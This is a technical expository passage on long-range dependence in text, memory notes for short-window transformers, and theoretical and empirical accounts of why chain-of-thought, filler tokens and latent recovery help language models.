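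Chen and colleagues use their measurement to derive a necessary condition, the L²M condition. The history state, meaning everything a model stores about the past, must grow at least as fast as L^β for the model to capture all the dependence in longer and longer texts. An ordinary transformer meets the condition because it stores vectors for every earlier token. A model with a fixed window and a fixed-size note fails to meet it, as does a state-space model such as Mamba, which compresses the past into a state of constant size.

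On 4,096-token stretches of old books, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million did about equally well on early tokens, but GPT-2 did better on later ones. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 did worse at first than a Mamba model more than twice its size, but matched it by the end. These results fit the condition, but the larger Mamba models have more parameters as well as a larger state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

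The evidence for the power law has limits. The measurements use language models to approximate the true distribution of English, and the main method of Chen and colleagues gives neither an upper nor a lower limit, because the errors in its two probabilities partly cancel. They believe both their methods underestimate the exponent, and they tested only English. Lufkin and colleagues found that program code and formal proofs in the language Lean behave differently from prose. In code, the benefit of doubling the context stays flat up to about 1,000 bytes and then declines, and in Lean it peaks at a few hundred bytes, so no single power law describes either.

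Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, found evidence for slower growth. She counted how often sequences of characters recur in novels and used the counts to estimate how entropy grows with sequence length. A power of the logarithm of the length often fitted the estimates as well as a power of the length, or better. For the novel *The Hermit of Far End*, the logarithmic fit explained more than 97% of the variation, compared with 90% to 96% for the power law. If the information shared by the two halves of a long text grew this slowly, notes much shorter than any power of the text length might be enough. But repeated sequences in that novel are at most about 60 characters long, and her measure gives extra weight to frequent sequences. The studies with language models are better evidence about memory because they cover much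 greater distances and measure the relevant quantity more directly.

### What would log-sized notes lose?

If the power law continues, a model with a fixed window and notes of size log n can't reproduce the full distribution of long English texts. Beyond some length, the shared information exceeds the model's memory, and the minimum divergence I − m grows with the length of the text.

However, mutual information counts every detail of the earlier text that helps predict the later text, including minor characters' names, favourite phrases, the spelling of "grey" and the layout of the headings. A model can lose most of these details without contradicting what it wrote earlier. In a detective novel, the culprit, the alibis and the clues found so far may fit on a page, while the earlier chapters contain many thousands of other bits that could help predict later chapters.

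A short note can keep a long text free of contradictions if it contains the commitments that later text relies on, and if the model avoids claims that depend on anything it has lost. Suppose a model is writing a novel and its notes omit the colour of the landlady's eyes. If it mentions her eyes again and guesses the colour, it may contradict chapter one. If it never mentions them again, the novel stays consistent. The model's output would still differ statistically from real novels, because across a thousand such novels it would refer back to small details less often.

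The answer to the tenant's question about the deposit is an extreme example. Recording that one bit, yes or no, would keep the twelve paragraphs from contradicting each other about the deposit, even though they share much more than one bit of information.

No one has measured how many bits of a novel or a legal opinion are commitments in this sense. The estimates by Chen and colleagues and by Lufkin and colleagues don't separate commitments from other information, so they don't show how much memory a model needs just to stay consistent.

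### Why few bits can still require a long window

The tree language needs only a few bits of memory, yet a model without notes needs a window that covers a fixed fraction of the text. This is puzzling because *Prediction with a Short Memory* proves that a window of I/ε tokens limits the average error per token to ε.

The proof of that theorem starts with any stretch of k tokens, where k is the window length. The mutual information between this stretch and everything before it is at most I. By the chain rule for information, this information is the sum of k terms, one for each token. Each term is how much the text before the stretch reveals about that token beyond what the preceding tokens in the stretch reveal. A k-token window includes all those preceding tokens and some older ones, so the model's error on each token is at most the corresponding term. The k errors add up to at most I, so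 their average is at most I/k.

This limits the error within one stretch, but the next stretch can add another I, because the evidence the model used has left the window and the model has to infer the same few bits again from new tokens. A text of n tokens has n/k stretches, so the total error can reach nI/k. A correct note removes this error in every stretch, because the model reads the bits instead of inferring them.

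The errors add up exactly because divergence has a chain rule as well. If p is the true language and q the model, then

D(p ‖ q) = Σ E[ D( p(next token | all earlier tokens) ‖ q(next token | last k tokens) ) ],

where the sum runs over all n positions and E is the average over true texts. The formula follows from writing the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities and taking the logarithm. With an average error of 0.001 nats, the total over 6,561 tokens is 6.6 nats. A typical true text is then about 700 times as probable in the true language as in the model.

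Even a much smaller error can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model, like the generator with a window of 81 leaves, wrote almost evenly split Ising texts about a third of the time instead of 3% of the time, but was otherwise perfect. Its total divergence would be only 0.29 nats, or about 0.00004 nats per token, which would be very hard to notice in an average score.

*Prediction with a Short Memory* concludes that average error does not distinguish dependencies that span ten tokens from those that span ten million, as long as they involve few bits. The paper suggests scoring models only at selected points, for example by their answers to questions about a text. It also proves that the window length in the theorem can't be shortened by more than a constant factor in general. The past and future of a source with N hidden states share at most log N bits of information. For every sufficiently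 large N and every ε below 1/4, there is such a source for which no predictor limited to the last c · log N/ε tokens, where c is a fixed constant, can achieve average error below ε.

The last k tokens contain little information about the root of the text because noise accumulates over the levels between them. In the example of height 8, the root of the last complete block of 81 leaves is four levels below the root of the text. The leaves identify their block's root almost perfectly, but that value has been copied with noise at each level and matches the root of the text only 83% of the time. The block therefore contains at most 0.34 bits of information about the root of the text. In a tree of height 16, the root of a block of the same size is twelve levels down, and its leaves contain at most 0.06 bits.

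The independent evidence about the root is in its other branches, each of which takes up a third of the text. The window has to reach into those branches, so it must grow in proportion to n, but a note can store the root in a single token.

### Window length as memory space

Theoretical computer science has a parallel result for solving problems, with memory measured by the number of tape cells that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, uses on an input of length n. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that transformers with a window of about s(n) tokens, and no limit on the number of intermediate tokens, can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that Turing machines can solve with about s(n) cells. The number and precision of each transformer's weights stay fixed as the input grows. The theorem applies when s(n) is at least n, since the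 window must hold the input.

One direction of the proof is simple. A Turing machine can imitate the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens, computing the next one and erasing the oldest. It needs little more space than those s(n) tokens take up, however many tokens the transformer writes in total.

For the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue, where the oldest token drops out of the front as each new token joins at the back. Before a symbol drops out, the transformer either writes it again to keep it or writes a new symbol to change it. The contents of the whole tape circulate through the window this way, much as a model rewrites its memory state after each stretch of text.

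A long trace therefore can't make up for a window too small to hold the necessary information, but it can give the model more time to compute. Some puzzles, such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, need only moderate memory to record the current position but may take an enormous number of steps to solve.

One step of the Turing machine can require a full pass through the queue, so t steps with s cells take on the order of t·s tokens. A calculation with a million steps and 1,000 cells would need about a billion. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens per step from the order of s to the order of s^c, while keeping the window proportional to s. The exponent c can be as small as desired if the transformer has enough layers and attention heads (the components that look up earlier tokens). The method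 uses several queues of different lengths, so that the transformer reaches recently used symbols quickly and moves the others less often. For a machine with two tapes and a transformer whose product of heads and layers is 6,000, a plausible figure for a large model, s^c is below 2 for any realistic s.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a transformer that runs the same block of layers L times for each token, which reduces both the window and the number of tokens by a factor of L. This doesn't break the lower bound on memory, because the transformer also stores separate vectors from each of the L passes, and together these still hold about s cells. The bound has to count such vectors because they can carry information from tokens that have already left the window. In a ten-layer transformer that keeps them, a window of 64 tokens allows influence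 from up to 631 positions.

### The rule for discarding tokens

In Li and Wang's theorem, longer inputs require longer windows, but a deployed model's window is fixed. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the power of such a model depends mainly on the rule for what happens when the window is full. They analyse a transformer with fixed weights, precision and window length under different rules.

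Under a summarising rule, the model replaces the contents of a full window with a short summary and continues reading, roughly as coding assistants do when they compress a long session. The whole system then has only a constant amount of memory, so it can't decide whether a string of arbitrary length is followed by an exact copy of itself. This is the recognition version of the earlier problem of generating a copy. There are more long strings than possible summaries, so two different strings must lead to the same summary, after which the model can't distinguish them.

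Under an appending rule, the input is in a queue outside the window. The model reads the first few tokens, adds a new one at the back and drops the first. Because the queue provides the memory, even a model with a two-token window can solve everything that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the input. If the model can also read and write an external store of unlimited size, it can carry out any computation.

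Cui and colleagues conclude that proofs in which the window grows with the input describe a family of models, one for each input length, and shouldn't count as proofs that a single deployed transformer can compute everything. The objection is correct, since a model that rewrites its state inside a fixed window has constant memory and can't handle trees above some height. But it matters little for the tree language, because the state grows only as log n. In the format that Gaitonde and colleagues use, a 64-token window fits two copies of the state for trees up to height 15. With three children per node, a tree of that height produces a text of more than 14 million leaves.

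### Copying errors

All these results assume that the model rewrites its state without mistakes. With a window of 64 tokens and a tree of height 8, it has to write the state at least 302 times per text. The share of texts with no state errors is 74% if each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of an error, but only 5% if the chance is 1%.

But errors differ greatly in their effects. The table shows how long each hidden value stays in the state and how much of the text depends on it.

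| Levels below the root | Consecutive states that contain the value (about) | Leaves below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the root) | 302 | 6,561 |
| 1 | 101 | 2,187 |
| 2 | 34 | 729 |
| 3 | 11 | 243 |
| 4 | 4 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 27 |

A wrong value five levels down affects at most 27 leaves, and the model soon replaces it with a newly drawn one. The leaves in the window also give evidence about recent values, so a trained model might even correct the error. A wrong root stays in the state until the end, and the window contains little that could correct it. Values near the root are therefore the most harmful to lose and the hardest to recover from a short window.

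Suppose the errors are spread evenly across the eight values and eight address digits in the state. At an error rate of 1% per rewriting, a text contains three errors on average, but the recorded root stays unchanged in 83% of texts. The address is more likely to be corrupted, with at least one digit going wrong at some point in 78% of texts. An error in the last digit adds or removes a leaf or two, which punctuation in the window may reveal, but an error in the first digit can make the model skip or repeat a third of the text.

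In the Ising language, flipping the root partway through biases the rest of the text toward the opposite value, but in the colouring language changing the root can make the text impossible. Suppose there are three colours and the root has four children. The root is red, but the memory state changes it to blue after the second child. Each child must differ from the root, so the first two are blue or green and the last two are red or green. All three colours then appear among the four children with probability 1/2. If the leaves below the children fix these colours, the text is impossible because no colour is left for the root.

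If the model writes the root three times in each state and uses the majority at each rewriting, it loses the root only when at least two copies go wrong at once. This adds two tokens per state. With independent errors of 0.1% per copy, the chance of losing the root at some point in 302 rewritings drops from 26% to about 0.1%.

The trained models in the colouring experiments copied well enough without such measures, since almost all their texts were valid.

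### The conditions

A short memory state is enough to sample a language exactly if all of the following are true:

1. At every point in the text, a short summary together with the window makes all older text irrelevant to what follows. The mutual information gives a minimum length for this summary but doesn't guarantee that one of that length exists. The tree language meets the condition, the copied random string does not, and English probably does not for summaries of size log n.
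2. The model can write the summary in time. It must either draw the hidden values before the tokens that depend on them, or infer them while the window, together with the previous state, still contains all the relevant evidence.
3. The window has room for the old state, the text written since and the new state.
4. The rule for discarding tokens never removes a state before the model has finished its replacement.
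5. The model can compute the next stretch of text from the state and the window, using as many reasoning tokens as the computation takes.
6. Errors are rare compared with the number of rewritings, above all in values that the state carries for a long time, or the state contains enough redundancy to correct them.

If the aim is a text without contradictions and not the exact distribution, the summary needs to contain only what later text might contradict.

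## Do the tokens help by storing information, by adding computation or by making learning easier?

A model with a short window needs reasoning tokens to store information from earlier text that it can no longer read. But the tokens also help a chatbot with a two-line maths problem, which stays in the window throughout, so storing information can't be the only way they help. Researchers have proposed three other explanations, all of which can apply even when the window holds everything: the tokens add steps of computation, they make some functions easier to learn, or they connect facts that never appear together in the training data.

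### Steps of computation

A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. This limits how much sequential work the model can do between tokens.

Suppose a ball lies under the first of five cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap writes 3, 4, 4. Each of these tokens depends only on the previous position and one swap. A model that answers at once has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers. Complexity theorists believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for every number of swaps.

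Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of reasoning tokens affects what a transformer can compute:

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve by taking majority votes |
| about log n | at most what a Turing machine can do with about log n memory cells |
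| about n | everything a finite automaton can do, including the cups, but at most what a Turing machine can do in roughly n² steps |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove what the tokens add by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, with one token per machine step. The model uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote in the current tape cell, so the whole trace has to remain in context. In the tree theorem, by contrast, the context contains only the model's latest state and the current stretch of text.

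The second row of the table is consistent with that theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where log n reasoning tokens help, but they count the length of the whole trace. The notes that make the tree language exact have size log n in each memory state, and the whole trace is far longer than log n.

The limit is also fairly mild for the cups. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 10,000 swaps need only about 14 rounds. The limit is more serious for problems without a known parallel shortcut, such as deducing everything that follows from a long list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

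*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform between one written token and the next. For the model with 27 billion parameters, the limit is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in view. Increasing T from 1,024 to 131,072 raises the limit by only 140 operations, or about 1.2%, whereas each written token allows a new chain to begin.

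This limit still applies to the models of late 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure has grown slowly across open-weight models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. An architecture that fed its hidden vectors back to the bottom layer could do much more sequential work without writing any tokens.

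Blank tokens add a different kind of computation. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), the model receives identical blank tokens after its input and processes them all in parallel. Because these tokens are fixed in advance, they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, but they let the model do more calculations at once. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, a model could use n³ blank tokens and test one triple at each.

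Blanks add parallel work, rather than the sequential work that written steps add. With polynomially many blanks, a transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Repeating a block of layers about log n times, where n is the input length, extends this to problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) confirms these results for several types of attention and model widths, although a model with constant numerical precision can solve only a smaller class of problems.

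### Functions that are easier to learn with steps

A model may be able to compute a function and still fail to learn it from examples. The standard example is parity. The parity of a row of plus and minus signs is their product, which is − if the number of minus signs is odd and + otherwise. For − + + − +, the answer is +. A model that works through the row writes the running product − − − + +, where each token after the first is the previous token multiplied by the next sign in the row.

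In the harder version, only some positions count, and the learner has to find out which. With three signs, for example, the answer might be the product of the first and third. A learner that guesses "the first sign" is right whenever the third sign is +, which is half the time. Every other wrong choice of positions also gives the right answer half the time, so the learner can't tell from its accuracy whether it is close. With 50 signs, there are about 10^15 possible sets of positions.

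*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) states that variants of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, need on the order of 2^n steps to learn parities of n bits from answers alone. The difficulty depends on the method, because a program can find the positions that determine the parity by solving a system of linear equations if all the answers are correct. Nobody knows an efficient method if some of the answers are wrong.

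Intermediate tokens break the problem into parts that give separate feedback. Malach considers a model in which each token is the parity of at most k earlier tokens. Larger steps make the trace shorter but each step harder to learn. For 64 signs that all count, the trade-off looks like this:

| Largest number of tokens combined in one step | Tokens written | Possible sets for the first step |
|---|---|---|
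| 2 | 63 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 21 | 679,121 |
| 8 | 9 | 5.1 billion |
| 64 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

With a different kind of step, the model needs only about log n tokens. It counts the relevant minus signs and writes the count in binary, starting with the most significant digit. If there are 37, it writes 0100101, and the final 1 shows that the number is odd. To compute each digit, the model only has to compare a weighted sum of the input and the earlier digits with a threshold. A linear predictor can learn such a rule efficiently from examples that include the digits.

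In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a model that writes one bit at a time, writing 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They prove that when the training data include all the intermediate bits, linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time, because each bit gives one linear inequality for the weights. They also prove that no algorithm can learn the task in polynomial time from inputs and final answers alone, under an assumption that follows from the security of common encryption methods.

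In that example, a number of examples proportional to d² is enough with or without the steps, so the obstacle is the time needed to find the weights. In other cases, steps also reduce the number of examples needed. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove that a learner that sees every step needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on the length of the chain. If the learner sees only the final answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the type of model. Both theorems concern tasks with one correct answer, not the sampling of varied texts.

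Real training data contain worked solutions for some problems and only answers for others. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) imitates this mixture with a parity task, which consists of multiplying 50 signs (each +1 or −1). Some training sequences included the running products, and the rest gave only the answer. When a quarter of the sequences included the running products, a four-layer transformer that always chose the most probable next token scored about 50% after training on millions of sequences, no better than guessing. It succeeded only when at least about a third of the sequences included them.

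The first token explains this threshold. In a sequence with steps, it repeats the first input sign. In a sequence without steps, it is the final answer, which equals the first sign half the time. Suppose a quarter of sequences have steps. Then 25% of all sequences have steps and a first token that matches the first sign, while 37.5% have no steps and a first token that matches. After a match, the most probable next token is the end marker, so the model stops with an answer that is only a guess. Another step is more probable than the end marker only if more than a third of sequences have steps.

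Reinforcement learning, which here rewards correct answers, quickly makes responses with steps more common. These responses are always right once the model has learned the steps, while short ones are right half the time. Training only on the correct responses therefore doubles the odds of a response with steps in each round. A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, and a share of 1% passes one third after six. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% within a few rounds, while the typical response grew from 1 token to 50. If reinforcement learning began too early, responses could get longer without becoming correct.

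Parity isolates the learning explanation well because the model lacks neither information nor layers. All 50 signs are in the window, and Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a shallow transformer can represent the parity of any number of signs. With only 11 or 12 signs, training on the mixture eventually succeeded without reinforcement learning.

### Facts that never appear together

The remaining explanation, proposed in *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023), is that reasoning helps because training data are local, meaning that closely related facts often appear together and distant ones rarely do. A chain of steps connects the distant facts. For example, Wikipedia's article on France names the capital, and its article on Paris describes the climate, but few pages state the climate of France's capital in those words.

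The proof is for a chain of variables in which each depends directly only on the one before it. The training data contain only neighbouring pairs. The learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities.

Suppose there are three yes-or-no variables, and each agrees with the one before it 90% of the time. The first and third then agree 82% of the time. For neighbours, the learner's estimate is a mixture of the truth and equal odds. If the truth has a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 82% instead of 90%. The first and third never appear together in the data, so the learner's direct estimate for them is 50%. A learner that goes through the middle variable gets 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 70%, which is closer to the true 82%.

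In general, going through the intermediate variables gives a mixture of the truth, with weight λ, and equal odds, with weight 1 − λ. λ is the product of the weights of all the links, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The squared error is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, or 13% in the example. It is always smaller, but the advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer. (The proof also assumes that, for each value of a variable, the probabilities of reaching it from all values of another add up to 1, as they do here.)

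Prystawski and colleagues then tested the idea on Bayes nets, networks in which each variable depends directly on a few others. Each net had 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random links. From 100 such nets, the team chose the ten with the strongest dependencies between selected pairs of variables that had no direct link. It held out 25 of these pairs in each net, so no training sample contained both members of a pair. The team then tested how well a model could estimate the probability of one member given the other.

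Each training sample listed variables and their values in random order, such as "X17=0, X92=0, X5=1". To make the samples local, the program picked a random variable and included every variable within a few links of it, then dropped each one with 20% probability. In one of two control conditions, the values came from the correct net but the neighbourhoods came from a different one, so variables that appeared in the same sample often had little influence on each other. In the other, each sample contained nearly all the variables.

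For every net and condition, the team trained a ten-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters on 922 million tokens. It then compared four ways of estimating a probability:

- Direct prediction: the model gives the probability at once.
- Scaffolded generation: the model first fills in the variables that connect the two, in order.
- Free generation: the model itself chooses which variables to fill in before it reaches the target.
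- Negative scaffolding: the model fills in the same number of irrelevant variables.

The last three average the result over ten runs. With local training data, scaffolded and free generation were almost equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than direct prediction. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps, not just their number. Steps gave no substantial benefit in either control condition.

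Prystawski and colleagues also checked how often the freely generated variables separated the known variable from the target, meaning that they accounted for all of its influence:

| Training data | Traces that separate the variables | Clear benefit from steps |
|---|---|---|
| local neighbourhoods | 70% | yes |
| neighbourhoods from the wrong net | 34% | no |
| nearly all variables | 69% | no |

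The contrast between 70% and 34% suggests that models learn from local data which steps are useful. But writing the right variables isn't enough. In the last row, models trained on nearly all the variables wrote long lists, which separated the pair about as often but didn't improve their estimates. A model also needs accurate estimates for each link, and local samples provide a great deal of practice with these.

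Training on local data also took fewer tokens. Free generation reached its final accuracy after about 200 million tokens of local data. Direct prediction needed about 650 million tokens to match it, even though its training samples contained all the variables and no pairs were held out. Part of this threefold difference may come from the format. In the test, the model predicts a variable from a single known value. Only the second variable in a list is predicted this way, so these predictions come up more often in short local lists than in lists of 100 variables.

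The theorem's learner has no information about pairs it hasn't seen, but the trained networks evidently inferred something about such pairs without writing any steps, although less accurately. With local data, their direct estimates for held-out pairs were as far from the target's overall frequency as their estimates for pairs they had seen together.

Later work finds that large language models can also connect facts without writing out the steps. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, and it answered 61% correctly this way. They cite Biran and colleagues, who found that models identify the intermediate fact in early layers and use it in later ones. Copying a late internal state back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model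 had apparently stored the facts but had too few layers left to combine them, so a failure that looks like missing training data can instead come from too little computation.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time. The table shows what should happen to a model that fails without notes:

| Change | Missing information | Too few steps | Hard to learn | Facts never seen together |
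|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window that holds everything | removes the problem | no help | no help | no help |
| Uninformative filler tokens | no help, and they take up room | help with parallel work only | no help | little help |
| More layers | no help | help | little help | may help to connect facts silently |
| More or different training data, still without notes | no help | no help | may help eventually | helps if the facts appear together |

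These predictions assume a failure has a single cause, but real failures can have several. Even in the tree language, notes may do more than store information. Gaitonde and colleagues call their mechanism statistical, because a short window loses information, in contrast to the computational mechanism described by Malach and by Joshi and colleagues. But the training texts in Gaitonde and colleagues' work also contained the correct hidden values, the same kind of help that makes parity learnable. And if the window held the whole text, a model without notes might still have too few layers for a very tall tree, since the natural way to infer the root works upwards one level at a time.

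Gaitonde and colleagues varied the window size without notes, and the results fit the memory explanation. Other researchers have tested filler tokens on large language models. In these experiments the whole question fits in the context window, so any gain must come from something other than access to more distant text.

Early attempts failed. As Brauer and colleagues recount, Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots and found no benefit, and Pfau and colleagues could teach small transformers to use dots only with special training. Newer models benefit without such training. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, with these results:

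| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name that the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question didn't help, because a transformer can't use a question at positions before it. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but numbers or letters in scrambled order gave a gain about ten percentage points smaller on the first task. A scrambled sequence may distract the model, so a filler control has to use tokens that are easy to ignore.

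Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out the steps for the equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it. When it wrote dots instead, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over many positions. This fits the theory that blank tokens add room for parallel computation but not sequential depth.

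The gains from filler tokens vary widely between tasks and models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on three artificial tasks. Every type of filler helped the model count variables, but none helped with arithmetic, where its accuracy stayed near zero. In multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it almost to zero. No filler matched ordinary written reasoning on any task. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller models also respond differently to different fillers, and that more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced most of these models' performance.

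Filler tokens can store information in the internal vectors the model attaches to them, even though the tokens are meaningless to a reader. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the vectors at 100 dots from the first question to the second. On average, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Filler could therefore carry some information forward in a model that keeps such vectors after the oldest tokens leave the window. To rule this out, a control for the tree language would have to discard the vectors along with the tokens.

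The same kind of exchange would test written notes directly. An experimenter could swap the memory states of two Ising texts halfway through and leave the addresses unchanged. This would change only the stored content, not the number of tokens or the amount of computation. If the notes work as memory, each text should continue in the direction of the other text's root. If they help only by adding computation, the swap should make no difference.

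## How can a model learn what to write down, and does this work in large language models?

When Gaitonde and colleagues trained transformers to keep notes, the program that generated the texts also supplied the notes, because it had access to every hidden value. Ordinary text, such as a legal opinion, has no labels for the hidden topic behind each paragraph. To learn what to record, a model could instead infer the hidden values from the visible text, or try different notes and learn from the results. Theorists have studied how to recover hidden values in artificial languages, while work on large language models relies on worked examples, rewards for correct answers, or both.

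### Recovering hidden values from text

The theory uses the random hierarchy model, the tree grammar that Ren and colleagues also study. It has L levels of hidden symbols above the visible tokens, with v symbols at each level. Every symbol can expand into any of m groups of s symbols, with equal probability. No two symbols share an expansion, so each group has only one possible parent. The learner doesn't know the expansions and has to find out which groups are synonyms, meaning they come from the same parent symbol.

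This is easy when the learner can see the hidden symbols, because it can read the rules off the examples. Otherwise, it has to rely on synonyms occurring in the same surroundings. Someone who knew no English could notice that "the dog" and "a cat" come before the same kinds of phrases, and conclude that they belong to one category.

Ren and colleagues give the learner each text together with its root symbol. They prove that an L-layer convolutional network, trained one layer at a time, then needs about m^L examples. The lowest layer learns to predict the root from a single group of tokens. Two synonyms give exactly the same probabilities for the root, while for other pairs the probabilities differ by about m^(−L/2). Detecting a difference of size δ takes about 1/δ² examples, so detecting this one takes about m^L. Once the layer's outputs separate the synonym classes, the next layer can use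 them in place of the hidden parents and repeat the process one level up. Most text doesn't come with a label of this kind, though some does, such as a film review with a star rating.

The algorithm in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) uses only the visible text. For each group of tokens, it counts how often each symbol appears in a nearby group whose parent is a sibling of the first group's parent. It then sorts groups with similar counts into v clusters and replaces each group with the name of its cluster. With s = 2, a text of 64 tokens becomes 32 cluster names, which the algorithm treats as a new text. It repeats these steps until only the root is missing.

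The method needs few examples because it always compares close relatives. Each random choice among m expansions on the path between two symbols weakens their correlation, and multiplies the number of examples needed to detect it by m. A learner that predicts visible tokens faces a longer path for every level it climbs. A learner that predicts its own cluster names faces a path of three choices at every level. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the requirements are:

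| What the learner predicts | Texts needed | With v = 10, m = 5, L = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The root, from labelled texts | m^L | 15,625 |
| Visible tokens | v · m^(L+1) | 781,250 |
| Its own cluster names | v · m³ | 1,250 |

In experiments with five hidden levels, the number of texts the clustering algorithm needed grew as m^(3.1 ± 0.3). For a neural network built as a stack of predicting and clustering modules, the exponent was 2.9, and the number of texts it needed stayed the same for trees of three to seven levels.

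Korchinski and colleagues also tested data2vec, an existing training method in which a network receives a partly masked text and predicts the internal vectors that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the complete text. With four hidden levels, the exponent was 2.8. Transformers of the same size that predicted the masked tokens themselves followed the much steeper law, with an exponent of 5. In the data2vec network, synonyms moved closer together than unrelated groups at every hidden level, and this took about the same amount of training data for each level. An ordinary training method can therefore find the hidden tree without being explicitly trained to do so.

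The recovered symbols would work well as notes. Their names are arbitrary, but a model can keep a consistent record under any names. The root is missing, but a generator does not need it, because all v · m possible groups directly below the root are equally likely and the generator can draw one at random. Korchinski and colleagues did not use the symbols to generate text, but they suggest training generative models on such symbols as future work.

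The proof also requires each group to have only one possible parent. In the Ising language, the group + + − can come from either parent. With three children per node, the eight possible groups have four different sets of neighbour counts, one for each number of plus signs, but the parent has only two values. Clustering would therefore recover the strength of the evidence about the parent instead of the parent's value. A model could still build a correct note from that evidence, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. The theorem also assumes that every node has the same number of children and that no symbol can reappear inside its own expansion, whereas in natural language a clause can contain another clause.

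### Carrying over the latest reasoning

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes Delethink, a system that uses a very simple note, the last part of what the model wrote. The model first reasons about a problem for up to 8,192 tokens. Software then clears the context and restarts the model with only the problem, the first hundred tokens of its reasoning and the latest 4,096 tokens. The model writes up to 4,096 more, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, it has written up to 24,576 reasoning tokens without ever having much more than 8,192 in its context.

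The software also discards the old tokens' internal vectors and computes new ones for the text it keeps. Information from deleted reasoning can therefore reach later rounds only as written words, which an ordinary sliding window doesn't guarantee.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the token limit and 0 otherwise. The method credits all rounds of an attempt with its final reward, without anyone specifying what a good note contains. If a useful intermediate result near the end of one round leads to a correct answer three rounds later, the model becomes more likely to write such results there.

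After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with Delethink scored higher on three sets of competition problems than the same model trained with all 24,000 reasoning tokens in view. The two were about equal on science questions and programming tasks. A model trained with a full context of only 8,000 tokens did 5.5% worse than Delethink, so the later rounds helped.

The difference grew when the models could reason for longer than in training. The full-context model stopped improving at about its training limit, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, still carrying only about 4,000 tokens from one round to the next. The resets also save computation, because each token in a full context attends to all earlier tokens. For traces that average roughly 95,000 tokens, the team estimates that training on one H100 GPU would take 27 months with a full context and 7 months with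 resets.

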